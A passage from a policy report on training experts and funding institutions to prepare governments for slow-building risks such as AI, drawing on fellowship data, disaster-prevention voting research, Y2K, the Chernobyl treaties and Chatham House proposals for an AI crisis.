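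This is good evidence that fellowships cause people to enter government, though a lottery for places would give stronger evidence. Comparing how each group's employment changed removes any constant difference between the groups, but it cannot fully rule out that selectors picked candidates who were about to become keener on government anyway. The comparison also measures only whether people worked in government, not whether they became senior or did the job well.

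Among the finalists who missed out, 57% also worked in government at some point. So even if most of a programme's alumni enter the field it trains for, many of them might have done so without it. The AI and science fellowships have mainly published figures on how many alumni enter the field.

MATS is the largest research training programme in AI safety. Its fellows work with an experienced mentor, and MATS reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded an active start-up in the field. In a fundraising appeal, its co-director Ryan Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. Nobody knows what share of fellows would have entered the field anyway. If half would have, Kidd's figures would mean 30 extra people in the field for every 100 fellows, at $136,000 each.

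In a survey of 123 MATS alumni, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional contacts and 21 with providing a mentor's reference. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond and that the answers are personal opinions. Still, the answers suggest that much of the benefit comes from access to employers. A government could provide some of that access more cheaply by making its own jobs easier to find and apply for.

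Policy fellowships place specialists in government offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, sends experts in AI and biotechnology to federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship* reports that every fellow has found a placement and that a large majority of alumni stay in policy or public service. TechCongress had placed 130 technologists in Congress by late 2025, and its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts 35 who went on to full-time congressional jobs.

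The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much older scheme. By its own figures, quoted by 80,000 Hours, 40–50% of fellows continue in policy the following year and 20–25% return to their previous sector. In California, 84% of alumni work in policy-related careers, but only 36% work in state government. The 84% figure is the fairer measure for a field that also needs people in universities and nonprofits, but the 36% figure is the relevant one for filling the 40 senior government posts.

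Secondments let people move to another institution without resigning. The British *Directory of exchange schemes from academia to policy* lists several, including year-long British Academy placements for researchers in early or mid-career. The ESRC, Britain's social science funder, began a scheme in 2021 with 24 fellows, and its *Stepping Out* (2024) is an early evaluation. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits and share the cost with them. Secondments work best for expertise that goes out of date outside a laboratory, but most people return to their old jobs afterwards, as intended.

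Short tours of duty are similar, except that the person joins the government for a fixed term. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, plans cohorts of 1,000 fellows serving one or two years, and more than 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank supportive of President Trump, asks Congress for $50 million to cover a third of the salaries, which implies a salary of about $150,000 per fellow. Tours bring in current skills quickly, but filling 40 posts with two-year tours means finding 20 new people every year, and nobody would have more than two years' experience in the post.

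A doctorate is the slowest form of training before work begins. Kidd does not think AI safety researchers need one, but it is often an entry requirement for science policy, and all 172 of California's fellows had doctorates. Doctoral training also depends on research budgets. Zhang (2025), in *Funding Cuts Hit STEM Career Pipelines*, reported that the US National Science Foundation had ended dozens of its most prestigious grants for young faculty, who would supervise the next students.

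Careers inside the civil service are the only route that reliably produces people with 15 years' experience of government. One reason to start recruiting now is that many current employees are near retirement. In 2023 the federal government had nearly seven times as many employees over 50 as under 30, and a third of the workforce could retire within four years. If the government keeps their posts, recruits could be promoted faster than their predecessors were.

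| Route | Length | Cost or pay | Recent intake | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | About 3–6 years | Depends on country and funder | Varies by subject | Opinions of practitioners |
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, then 6–12 months for some | $40,800 per extra fellow | About 120 per cohort | Where alumni went |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Up to 2 years | $78,000 to over $190,000 a year in pay | 35 in 2026 | Where alumni went |
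| TechCongress | About 1 year | Donors pay | 15 in 2026 | Where alumni went |
| AAAS | 1 year | Budget of over $16 million | 281 in 2024–25 | Where alumni went |
| California fellowship | 1 year | $30 million endowment for up to 10 places a year | About 15 | Where alumni went |
| British secondments | Often 1 year | Depends on the scheme | 24 in the ESRC pilot | Early evaluation |
| US Tech Force | 1–2 years | About $150,000 a year in pay | 1,000 planned | Too new |
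| Civil service career | 15 years or more | Ordinary salaries | 560 in the example | Causal for entry through some fellowships |

The example is ambitious, since Horizon at its 2026 size would take 16 years to train 560 people, even if all of them joined the government. A country that needs 40 senior officials will have to rely mainly on ordinary recruitment and use fellowships to supply the skills it misses.

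### How science policy and AI safety grew

Expertise in a new subject can start with very few people. AAAS placed seven fellows in Congress in 1973. By 2024–25, according to AAAS's *Program History*, it had a class of 281 and 4,645 alumni. The annual intake had grown by an average of about 7.5% a year for half a century.

California copied the AAAS model and still needed years to establish it. Some legislators at first said they did not want scientists telling them what to do. The founders had set up an advisory committee in 2008 whose members knew the legislature, and it found a few politicians willing to try hosting a fellow. Those politicians' approval later persuaded donors more than anything the scientists could say. The programme expanded to state agencies after ten years and secured a permanent endowment after fourteen, when the state had surplus money.

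AI governance, a field Dafoe was still trying to found around 2016, has grown faster. About 45 researchers listed it as an interest on Google Scholar in 2022, and more than 300 did by 2025. Some had probably worked on related questions for years and only changed how they described their work.

Counts of the whole field are rougher. One estimate is that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on governance, policy and other non-technical work, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. It relies on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and it misses people who work on safety part-time. Its figures for earlier years have risen with each revision, so part of the apparent growth comes from better counting.

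In her March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports her count for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI as about 373 out of more than 11,000 staff, or 3.4%. The percentage is rough because the companies define safety work differently. Even if the true number were three times as high, the field would be small enough for a few dozen resignations to matter.

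AI safety is now mainly short of experienced people. Research fellowships in the field were expected to produce 2,000–2,500 fellows in 2026, about twice the estimated size of the whole field a year earlier. Many are beginners, and there are too few senior researchers to supervise them. Ord's argument that early recruiting multiplies later work depends on recruits eventually being able to teach others. Where supervisors are scarce, funding a research manager or a mid-career transfer will probably achieve more than funding another beginner.

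### Pay, hiring and security clearance

Governments cannot match what AI companies pay. In the United States, the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025 and the executive scale at $250,600. Salvador and colleagues put the median pay of software engineers at AI companies at over $500,000. Bonuses do not make up the difference, because they count towards the $250,600 limit unless the federal personnel office grants an exemption for a critical post.

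Low pay does not keep every good candidate away. Von Bismarck-Osten, in *Who Enters the Public Sector?*, finds that the most educated people entering work in England have become more likely to join the public sector since just before the financial crisis. But that result covers all graduates, and an AI engineer gives up far more money than a historian by joining government. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that this made testing experts especially hard to recruit. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wants the government's AI testing centre to attract them for tours of duty. It makes sense to save exemptions from the pay limit for the few posts that need a top engineer, and to fill the rest with people who want a government career for its own sake.

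Slow hiring is easier to fix. Federal recruitment takes 98 days on average, more than twice as long as in the private sector. A three-month delay hardly matters in a 15-year plan, but candidates with other offers may not wait. Linos argues in an interview with Harvard Kennedy School that fellowships help partly because people apply once and the programme matches them to a post. Ordinary recruitment could work the same way. An authority that runs through 2028 already lets agencies skip many of the usual steps when they hire for technical AI roles. Salvador and colleagues think attracting suitable candidates is now the harder part.

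Some posts also require a security clearance, and many of those are open only to citizens. Departments can begin vetting when recruits join, years before they need access to secrets, and renew the clearances of people who leave but might return. This costs money for staff who may never use their clearance, but in an emergency, an expert without one might be excluded from officials' discussions of the evidence.

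### Keeping people, and getting them back

Linos suggests that fellows stay partly because they join as a group and support one another, and partly because the fellowship is prestigious. A department can build similar support by recruiting in cohorts and keeping members in touch after they disperse. The US Digital Corps places young technologists in more than a dozen agencies but gives them all one home base, according to its director (Kuang, 2026, *Celebrating largest ever Digital Corps graduating cohort*). California appoints alumni as mentors and since 2023 has employed someone to look after the network.

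The government can also rehire people who have left. In the example, about 400 of the 560 entrants have left after 15 years. Bringing back one in twenty of them at a senior level would supply 20 officials, half of what the government needs. Planning for that rate of return from the start would cut the number of entrants needed to about 370. Departments would have to keep track of former staff, and promotion rules would have to give credit for experience gained elsewhere.

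Even a good network cannot protect a group that works in one place. In 2025, the Trump administration closed the Presidential Management Fellows programme, long a route to leadership in the federal civil service. Hundreds of fellows lost their jobs or went on leave, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025). A climate science fellowship that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had funded since 1991 also stopped, ten researchers went on unpaid leave, and the next class never received offers, as EHN's *Fellowship for U.S. climate scientists paused amid federal budget review* reports.

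Planners can reduce this danger by spreading people across national agencies, legislatures, state or regional governments and universities. Some of them will be in the wrong place when the crisis comes, but they will still be working on the subject, and a government can move them faster than it can train somebody new.

### Who pays, who gets in and what they go on to do

Outside funding is the most common objection to policy fellowships. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* criticised Horizon's ties to the effective altruism movement and noted that some fellows had worked on policies the movement cares about. That overlap alone is not evidence of wrongdoing, since fellows in an AI policy programme are expected to work on AI policy. But a funder can influence a government simply by deciding which kind of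 expert the government can borrow free of charge.

TechCongress guards against this by taking no corporate money, limiting each funder to 20% of its budget and holding no policy positions. It also says its funders have no say in who becomes a fellow or where fellows work. Those rules protect against control by one donor, though not against a group of donors with similar opinions. If the government pays the salaries and chooses the fellows, the objection largely disappears, but then one administration can close the programme. A mixture of public and private money from several sources is safer than either alone.

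Conflicts of interest are more serious when the expert comes from an AI company. Federal rules can require recruits to sell shares in companies affected by their work, which puts off people whose wealth is in their employer's stock. Salvador and colleagues propose a reserve of specialists who would serve up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. Such a person could help a department install software without much risk, but somebody who tests AI models for the government should not return the following week to a company that develops them. For these testing posts, the rule on shares is worth keeping even though it puts off some candidates.

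A small field can also recruit people who all think alike. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 MATS programme. MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, with a language model doing part of the screening. A single scoring system is fairer in some ways than letting each mentor choose, but any bias in it affects every applicant. The remedy is to recruit more widely and put people with different views on the selection panel. California draws 48% of its fellows from universities outside the state. TechCongress first looked for people with science or engineering backgrounds, but has since taken journalists, geneticists and economists.

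Skills may also go out of date. Khan (2026), in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, explains that the programme had to widen its idea of a technologist as technology policy spread into health, housing and other subjects. Someone chosen in 2015 for one technical specialism might not have met the needs of 2026. Short secondments back to a laboratory every few years would help senior staff keep up and cost much less than training a replacement.

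The most serious objection is that programmes meant to make AI safer may supply staff to the companies racing to build it. In a 2024 analysis of its alumni, MATS found three who described themselves as working on AI capabilities, including two at Anthropic working on pretraining, the main stage of building a model. A later rough check of 647 profiles from nine fellowships found that about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. These numbers are small, and some of these people would have joined such companies anyway.

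The counts leave out safety research that makes a product more useful and so may speed up its development. They also give every job equal weight, although one exceptional engineer can matter more than twenty average ones. Funders could ask programmes to publish each year how many alumni work at AI companies and in what roles. They could also ask programmes to track rejected finalists, so that donors could see whether the programme had changed where people work.

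## How to win support before a crisis, and how to use one that comes

Trained staff, flood barriers and AI testing units cost money years before anyone sees the benefit. The usual explanation for why governments delay this spending is that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for prevention. Election results support this, yet most people say in surveys that they want more prevention. These findings can both be correct, and the reason matters to anyone seeking a budget to prepare for a future danger.

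### Elections reward relief

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared county results in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They classed payments such as crop compensation as relief, and work such as flood control and hazard planning as preparedness. Their model controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, so the results depend on how spending changed within each county.

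From 1985 to 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on the vote. The margin of error in the same model suggests that a similar increase in preparedness spending could have gained the party little more than 0.1 points.

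Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it funded shared purposes such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness money pays for things people share, so its failure to win votes may partly reflect a preference for private benefits. Counties also received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party at the previous election.

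Healy and Malhotra then estimated how much damage preparedness prevents. They found that spending 1% more over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so the extra 1% prevented about $49.4 million of it. That 1% cost $6.7 million, which gives the saving per dollar in one cycle:

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

Flood defences last longer than one four-year cycle, so the estimate also includes later savings. It assumes 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, which together divide the value of the savings by about 1.47 every four years. The savings are worth $5.00 in the next cycle, $3.39 in the one after, then $2.30 and so on, for a total of about $15.

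That figure is a rough average. The statistical error in the 0.105% alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. Governments also tend to do the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would probably prevent less damage than the average one. But preventing even $3 of damage would justify spending $1.

### What voters say they want

Voters may ignore preparedness spending because they dislike it or because they never hear about it. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked American adults whether the government should put disaster prevention or relief first. They surveyed 2,932 people in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after public concern about COVID-19 had faded, and found similar priorities both times. In 2021, 69% wanted prevention put first and 20% wanted relief put first. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also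 favored prevention.

These opinions were fairly firm. Before the survey mentioned either policy, 30% of respondents had brought up prevention in their own words and 33% had brought up relief. Gilens and colleagues also gave some people only arguments for prevention and others arguments for both policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for prioritising prevention averaged 0.80 in the first group and 0.72 in the second.

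Respondents then considered a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster policy. The share who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points when the money went to prevention, but by only 1.5 points when it went to relief.

Real ballots give weaker support. Gilens and colleagues found that voters approved 82% of the 11 disaster-prevention referendums that state legislatures put on general-election ballots between 1990 and 2022, compared with 75% of all referendums legislatures put on those ballots. One more defeat among the 11 would have reversed the comparison. Legislatures also choose what to put on the ballot, sometimes just after a disaster. The results suggest that voters like prevention about as much as the other measures legislatures put to them.

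In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median answer gave preparedness about $48 million. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is less than half, while Gilens and colleagues see it as strong support. The second reading is more convincing because the federal government had spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, a ratio that would give preparedness about $3 million of the $100 million.

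People who had lived through a disaster did not support preparedness more than others, but patient people did. Bechtel and Mannino told some respondents that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, and those respondents allocated about $5 million more to preparedness.

### How prevention can be popular and still win no votes

An experiment in Malawi suggests one reason for the gap. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) showed 810 people in a flood-prone region six pairs of imaginary parliamentary candidates and asked which candidate in each pair they would vote for. The descriptions randomly varied whether a candidate had worked hard on a preparedness plan and, separately, whether the plan had limited the damage.

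Voters rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparedness. But they rewarded a candidate whose preparedness plan had worked about as much as one who had donated money to the village. Hartmann concludes that people value prevention but doubt that it will work. Voters who saw more examples of successful plans during the experiment also seemed to reward preparedness effort more, although this evidence is only suggestive.

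A politician's reward therefore depends on more than how many people like a policy:

votes influenced = people who prefer the policy × share who hear about it × share who believe it works

Among 1,000 voters who divide as in the American survey, 690 prefer prevention and 200 prefer relief. If only 10% of the first group hear about a new flood channel, and half of those believe it will work, the channel can influence about 35 votes. If 90% of the second group hear about relief payments, and 90% of those believe the payments help, relief can influence 162. The percentages for hearing and believing are invented, but they show how the less popular policy can win more votes.

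Local projects may be the best publicity for prevention. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave selected communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 percentage points better for the party in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the counties could explain this. The incoming Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the damage.

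An agency seeking support could start with a small project that people can visit, let the responsible politician open it, and publish what it cost and what damage it prevented. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward larger projects more than small ones, so a bigger budget alone is unlikely to win more support.

This evidence comes mostly from floods, storms and familiar diseases, and it may not apply to rarer risks. People in southern Malawi see a flood almost every year and can judge whether a plan worked, but nobody can judge policies on AI takeover from repeated experience. The $15 estimate also relied on thousands of observations of past damage, and no such data exist for an unprecedented catastrophe. A voter who prefers prevention in general may still oppose a particular measure. Gilens and colleagues note that opposition to climate policy can be strong when people notice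 what it will cost them.

After a flood, a government can compensate the victims, so relief is a real alternative to prevention. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, which strengthens the case for prevention but doesn't make prevention any more visible. A minister also cannot predict from the survey results how voters would react to a tax that pays for AI safety.

### Other reasons governments delay

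Organised groups can outweigh a majority that cares less. Disaster victims are a natural lobby for relief, because they know who they are and need help at once. The people a prevention programme would save usually do not know who they are, while the companies that would pay for it know exactly what they stand to lose. Fossil-fuel companies, for example, had a strong reason to resist limits on emissions. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. That figure covers every issue the industry lobbies on, so it measures access to officials rather than opposition to safety rules.

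Advocates can offset some of this by recruiting groups that benefit from prevention. Insurers lose money when houses flood, construction firms earn money building defences, and fire services want training. Their support makes a programme harder to cut, though they will also push for the measures that benefit them most.

A second obstacle is that today's government pays for preparedness while later ones get much of the benefit. On Healy and Malhotra's assumptions, only about a third of the savings arrive in the first election cycle after the spending. A flood barrier that takes 30 years to build provides no protection during the terms of several governments. Voters seem less short-sighted than this suggests, since they rewarded disaster relief from earlier in a president's term about as much as relief from the final year. But politicians may still expect to leave office before they get any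 credit.

Responsibility is also divided. In the United States, federal grants often pay for work that states and towns carry out, so a resident may not know whom to credit for a levee or blame for a missing one. A town that expects national relief after a flood has less reason to pay for its own defences. Similarly, countries have less reason to contribute to work on a global risk when they can benefit from another country's efforts.

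Politicians can be wrong about what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research finding that American state legislators believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. They also describe an experiment in which researchers told randomly chosen local officials about newspaper coverage of an infrastructure failure that had caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase.

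Legislators' uncertainty about what their constituents support may be the cheapest obstacle to remove. A campaigner can commission a poll in a legislator's district that states the policy's cost in the question, then show the legislator the results. The poll should also ask whether people would change their vote over the policy, because broad support gives a politician little reason to act if it doesn't affect how people vote.

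### The year-2000 problem

Successful prevention can look like waste, because the disaster it prevented never happens. The year-2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is a familiar example. Many older programs stored a year as two digits and might have read "00" as 1900. Companies and governments worldwide spent $300–600 billion to find and correct these dates, by the estimate of Gartner, a technology research firm. Few serious failures followed on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger.

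Sceptics of the Y2K effort have some good evidence. Italy, Russia and some other countries did much less to prepare than the United States or Britain, and many small businesses and schools did almost nothing, but few of them had serious problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that, for many systems, it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

But the danger was real in some important systems. Programmers corrected date errors before the deadline, and some they missed caused harm. In the last days of 1999, thousands of card terminals in British shops stopped accepting payments because they checked dates a few days ahead. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

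The comparison between countries is also less damning than it looks. Countries that did little often relied less on old custom software. They also owed some of their good luck to other people's work, since they bought products that international suppliers had already corrected, and late starters could use tools and lists of faults that others had paid to develop.

Y2K repairs to banks, power systems and other critical services were probably worthwhile, and some of the spending on minor systems probably was not. Nobody can say precisely how much of the total was well spent. Most large organisations were ready in time, so Y2K is a poor example of societies failing to prepare. It had a fixed date, a mechanism that engineers understood and a clear owner for each system, and slow risks usually lack at least one of these.

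An agency can guard against accusations of waste by collecting evidence before the danger passes. Before 2000, a bank could have set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of its payment system and recorded what failed. AI developers can test a model with and without a safeguard and publish the difference. Flood agencies can estimate what would have flooded each time they closed a barrier. An agency may also find through this testing that some of its work is unnecessary, and it should then stop doing that work.

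### When disasters change policy

If prevention is hard to fund in ordinary times, reformers may prefer to wait for a frightening event and act while people are paying attention. Political scientists call a rare, sudden and highly visible disaster a "focusing event."

Most disasters do not have this effect. Healy and Malhotra found that heavier damage in a county led to more relief there but no significant increase in preparedness. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, was an exception. Experts had already called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Katrina. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure passed easily even in Los Angeles County, though most of the work would not directly protect the county.

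Attention to flood protection then faded. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked hurricane protection first. The questions were not identical, but the difference in wording is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

Work that begins after a disaster can fall behind schedule once attention moves on. Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965 and led to a federal programme to build better levees. The programme's completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the levees were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

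A crisis can also draw money away from other dangers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal grants to firefighters rose sharply, mostly because of terrorism. Excluding those grants, preparedness spending for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, the year before Hurricane Katrina.

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London policy institute Chatham House, identify four conditions that help a crisis produce lasting reform. People have to see the event as a shared problem, someone with recognised authority has to take charge, there have to be institutions that can carry out decisions, and the main powers need a continuing reason to cooperate.

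Their best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. It hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how bank failures spread, and central banks already had the staff and powers to respond. Afterwards, governments created the Financial Stability Board from an earlier forum and agreed stricter capital rules for banks. The WannaCry cyber attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but no international body had the authority to make new global rules. COVID-19 was far deadlier than either crisis, yet countries responded in very different ways.

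The three cases suggest that whether a crisis leads to reform depends less on the severity of the harm than on whether a capable institution is already there to respond. Because the cases were hand-picked, they cannot show how often crises lead to reform.

### The agreements after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet authorities were slow to tell other countries. Only five months later, governments adopted two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them.

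| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1984 | IAEA publishes guidelines on emergency assistance |
| 1985 | IAEA publishes guidelines on reporting accidents |
| 26 April 1986 | The reactor explodes |
| 21 May 1986 | The IAEA's board decides to convene experts |
| Mid-August 1986 | The experts finish two draft treaties |
| 26 September 1986 | Governments adopt both |
| 27 October 1986 | The reporting treaty takes effect |

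According to an IAEA account, the negotiators began with two sets of guidelines from the previous two years, and experts from 62 countries still needed five weeks to draft the treaties. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had helped write the earlier reporting guidelines, which served as the basis for the new agreement. Diplomats could therefore start from language that the Soviet Union, a leading opponent of intrusive rules, already knew.

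The same history shows that guidelines alone achieve little. The Soviet Union had helped write guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, yet it still delayed reporting one. The head of its delegation blamed the delay on a failure to grasp the scale of the accident, and Soviet officials did not make clear whether the new treaty would have made a difference. Some governments also worried that the treaty's wording would allow similar delays.

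The treaties passed quickly partly because they required little of countries. The reporting treaty covers accidents that might send dangerous radiation across a border. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* explains that under the second treaty, each country decides for itself whether it can help. Neither treaty set safety standards for reactors. A binding treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in 1994, eight years after the accident.

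The notification agreement is still worthwhile, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties to it. The crisis helped governments turn modest, familiar guidelines into law within months, while the harder agreement took years. After an AI crisis, governments should likewise expect a reporting rule to pass sooner than a limit on what companies may build.

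### Chatham House's plans for an AI crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that strong global rules on AI are nearly impossible in normal times. The United States and China both seek an advantage, and China will not let outsiders inspect its most sensitive systems. Smaller powers worry about losing access to the technology. A serious crisis might change these positions, so governments should prepare now for the negotiations that would follow.

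The main proposal is to write "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance. Each would set out a fixed purpose and core duties, with separate modules that negotiators could use to adapt it to the crisis. For example, a biological threat might need different inspectors from a banking system failure. Chatham House compares this to a 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. American officials had a full draft ready years before other governments were willing to accept it.

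Other proposals would prepare people and equipment:

- National AI safety and security institutes would have formal duties in an emergency as well as in research, and allied institutes would form joint response teams.
- Governments would define emergency powers in advance, such as the power to demand data from a company or temporarily restrict an AI system.
- Officials in rival countries would keep direct lines of communication, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.
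- Developers would build in "circuit breakers" that block dangerous outputs, along with ways to shut a system down.
- Governments would rehearse how to establish the cause of an incident and explain it to the public.

The communication lines and rehearsals cost little and would help even if no treaty followed. RAND Europe has already run three such exercises with senior European officials. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes how participants played cabinet members while criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyber attacks. In the scenario, a rival model then appeared that was equally capable, had few safeguards and was free for anyone to download and run, so officials lost the influence they had had over the first developer. Shutdown switches are also weak against such models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands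 of people have already copied.

The treaty proposal is less certain to work. The financial crisis hurt every major economy and had a cause that experts could explain. An AI disaster might hurt one country much more than another, and its cause might be hard to establish. If Americans believed that a Chinese system had caused it, or Chinese people blamed an American one, the disaster could speed up the race instead of slowing it. Joint investigation is therefore one of the more important parts of the plan, though rivals would have to agree on access to evidence before a disaster gave either of them a reason to withhold it.

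### Keeping ready-made plans under scrutiny

A plan written for a crisis can become law before anyone has examined it properly. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. It included surveillance powers that officials had sought before without success, and many legislators complained that they had little time to read it. Congress had set many of the powers to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made most of them permanent.

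AI creates the same temptation. A security agency might ask for broad access to private data, or a large developer might offer a draft law whose costs would burden only its smaller rivals. Countries that had no part in the drafting may also have to live with the results. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that poorer countries had little influence over the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis.

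Chatham House wants courts and legislatures to supervise emergency powers, but it also wants those powers to start automatically when a defined condition is met. Automatic powers are safest when they are narrow and short-lived. For instance, a rule might let an official suspend one AI service for 72 hours and require a court's approval to extend the suspension. Permanent powers should require a separate vote after the emergency.

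A draft law is easier to scrutinise before a crisis than during one. A government can publish the draft, hold hearings, and invite and record objections from opponents. Some opponents will use the time to organise against the plan. But if the draft stays secret until the disaster, legislators will have to choose between passing a law they do not understand and passing nothing. An expiry date on the law helps only if somebody has to produce fresh evidence to renew it.

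### When the first event is the catastrophe

Waiting for a crisis works only if a smaller one comes first. It also has to lead to action, and leave enough time for that action to matter:

chance that waiting works = chance of a survivable warning × chance that governments act on it × chance that they finish in time

Suppose there is a 60% chance of a clear warning, a 50% chance that governments then act, and a 50% chance that they finish in time. Waiting for a warning would then work only 15% of the time (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5). Ready-made plans can raise the chances that governments act and finish in time, but not the chance of a clear warning.

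Concern raised by a crisis can fade before anything slow to build is finished. In New Orleans, concern about flood defences largely disappeared in under two years, while some of the capabilities needed for slow risks take ten years or more to build. Reformers should therefore use a crisis for decisions that legislators can complete immediately and that will be hard to abandon later, such as creating a legal duty or buying the land for a barrier.

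Relying on a crisis can also distort judgement. Someone whose plan needs a disaster has a reason to exaggerate a minor incident, and may put less effort into preventing a serious one. Wilkinson and colleagues say that crises are not desirable, and their proposals would be useful to a government even if it hopes never to need them.

If a government could pass a measure this year, it should not wait for a disaster to make the vote easier. Officials should keep drafts ready for measures that a legislature has already debated and rejected, or that rival governments will not yet accept, so that they can be proposed in a crisis. They should update those drafts every year or two.

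## How to keep an institution funded and competent until it is needed

Draft laws and emergency plans go out of date unless somebody maintains them, and the institution that does so may wait decades before they are needed. Meanwhile, governments change, budgets tighten and the people who remember why it exists retire. Its founders cannot prevent this, but their early choices affect how easily a later government can close it and whether its staff can still do the job when the emergency comes.

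### What founders can choose

Most of these choices reduce one danger and increase another.

| Choice | Protects against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Closure by one leader | Slow to pass and to amend |
| Executive order | A slow start | The next leader can cancel it |
| Multi-year money | One bad budget | Harder to move money to a new danger |
| Annual money | Years of spending on a failing body | A fresh chance of closure every year |
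| Independence | Suppression of bad news | Less inside information and influence |
| Closeness to ministers | Advice that arrives too late | Softer criticism, and staff lost to other crises |
| Single-risk mandate | Diversion to more urgent work | Little use if a different danger arrives |
| General mandate | Preparing for the wrong danger | Rare risks lose out to frequent ones |
| Everyday duties | Loss of skill | Routine work can crowd out preparation |

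A statute gives an institution less protection than it seems to. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the Obama White House set up a directorate for global health security, which the Trump administration merged into another directorate in 2018. Congress later passed a law requiring a permanent White House pandemic office. It opened in 2023, but the law could not make a president fill its posts, and the office lost almost all its staff after the change of administration in January 2025.

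Multi-year budgets help protect an agency against one hostile year, but much less against lasting opposition. Suppose each annual budget vote carries a 3% chance of closing the agency. Its chance of lasting 30 years is then 40% (0.97³⁰). If votes come only every five years and the risk per vote stays at 3%, that chance rises to 83% (0.97⁶). But if opposition builds up between votes, so that each one carries a 14% chance of closure, the agency's chance of lasting 30 years falls back to 40% (0.86⁶).

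A general mandate exposes staff to repeated interruption. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, cites evidence that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had forced the Cabinet Office to reorder its priorities. Each time, officials set aside work on less immediate dangers. A government can keep a general unit's flexibility and still protect a few of its posts from interruption, for example by requiring a minister's written approval before the people in them are moved to another crisis.

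Routine work is the cheapest way to keep skills in use. Operators of the Thames Barrier close its gates every month as a test. An AI testing institute gets similar practice because companies keep releasing new models. A unit whose only task is to update a plan gets no such practice, and its staff may first try to use the plan once a disaster is under way.

### Bodies that lasted and bodies that closed

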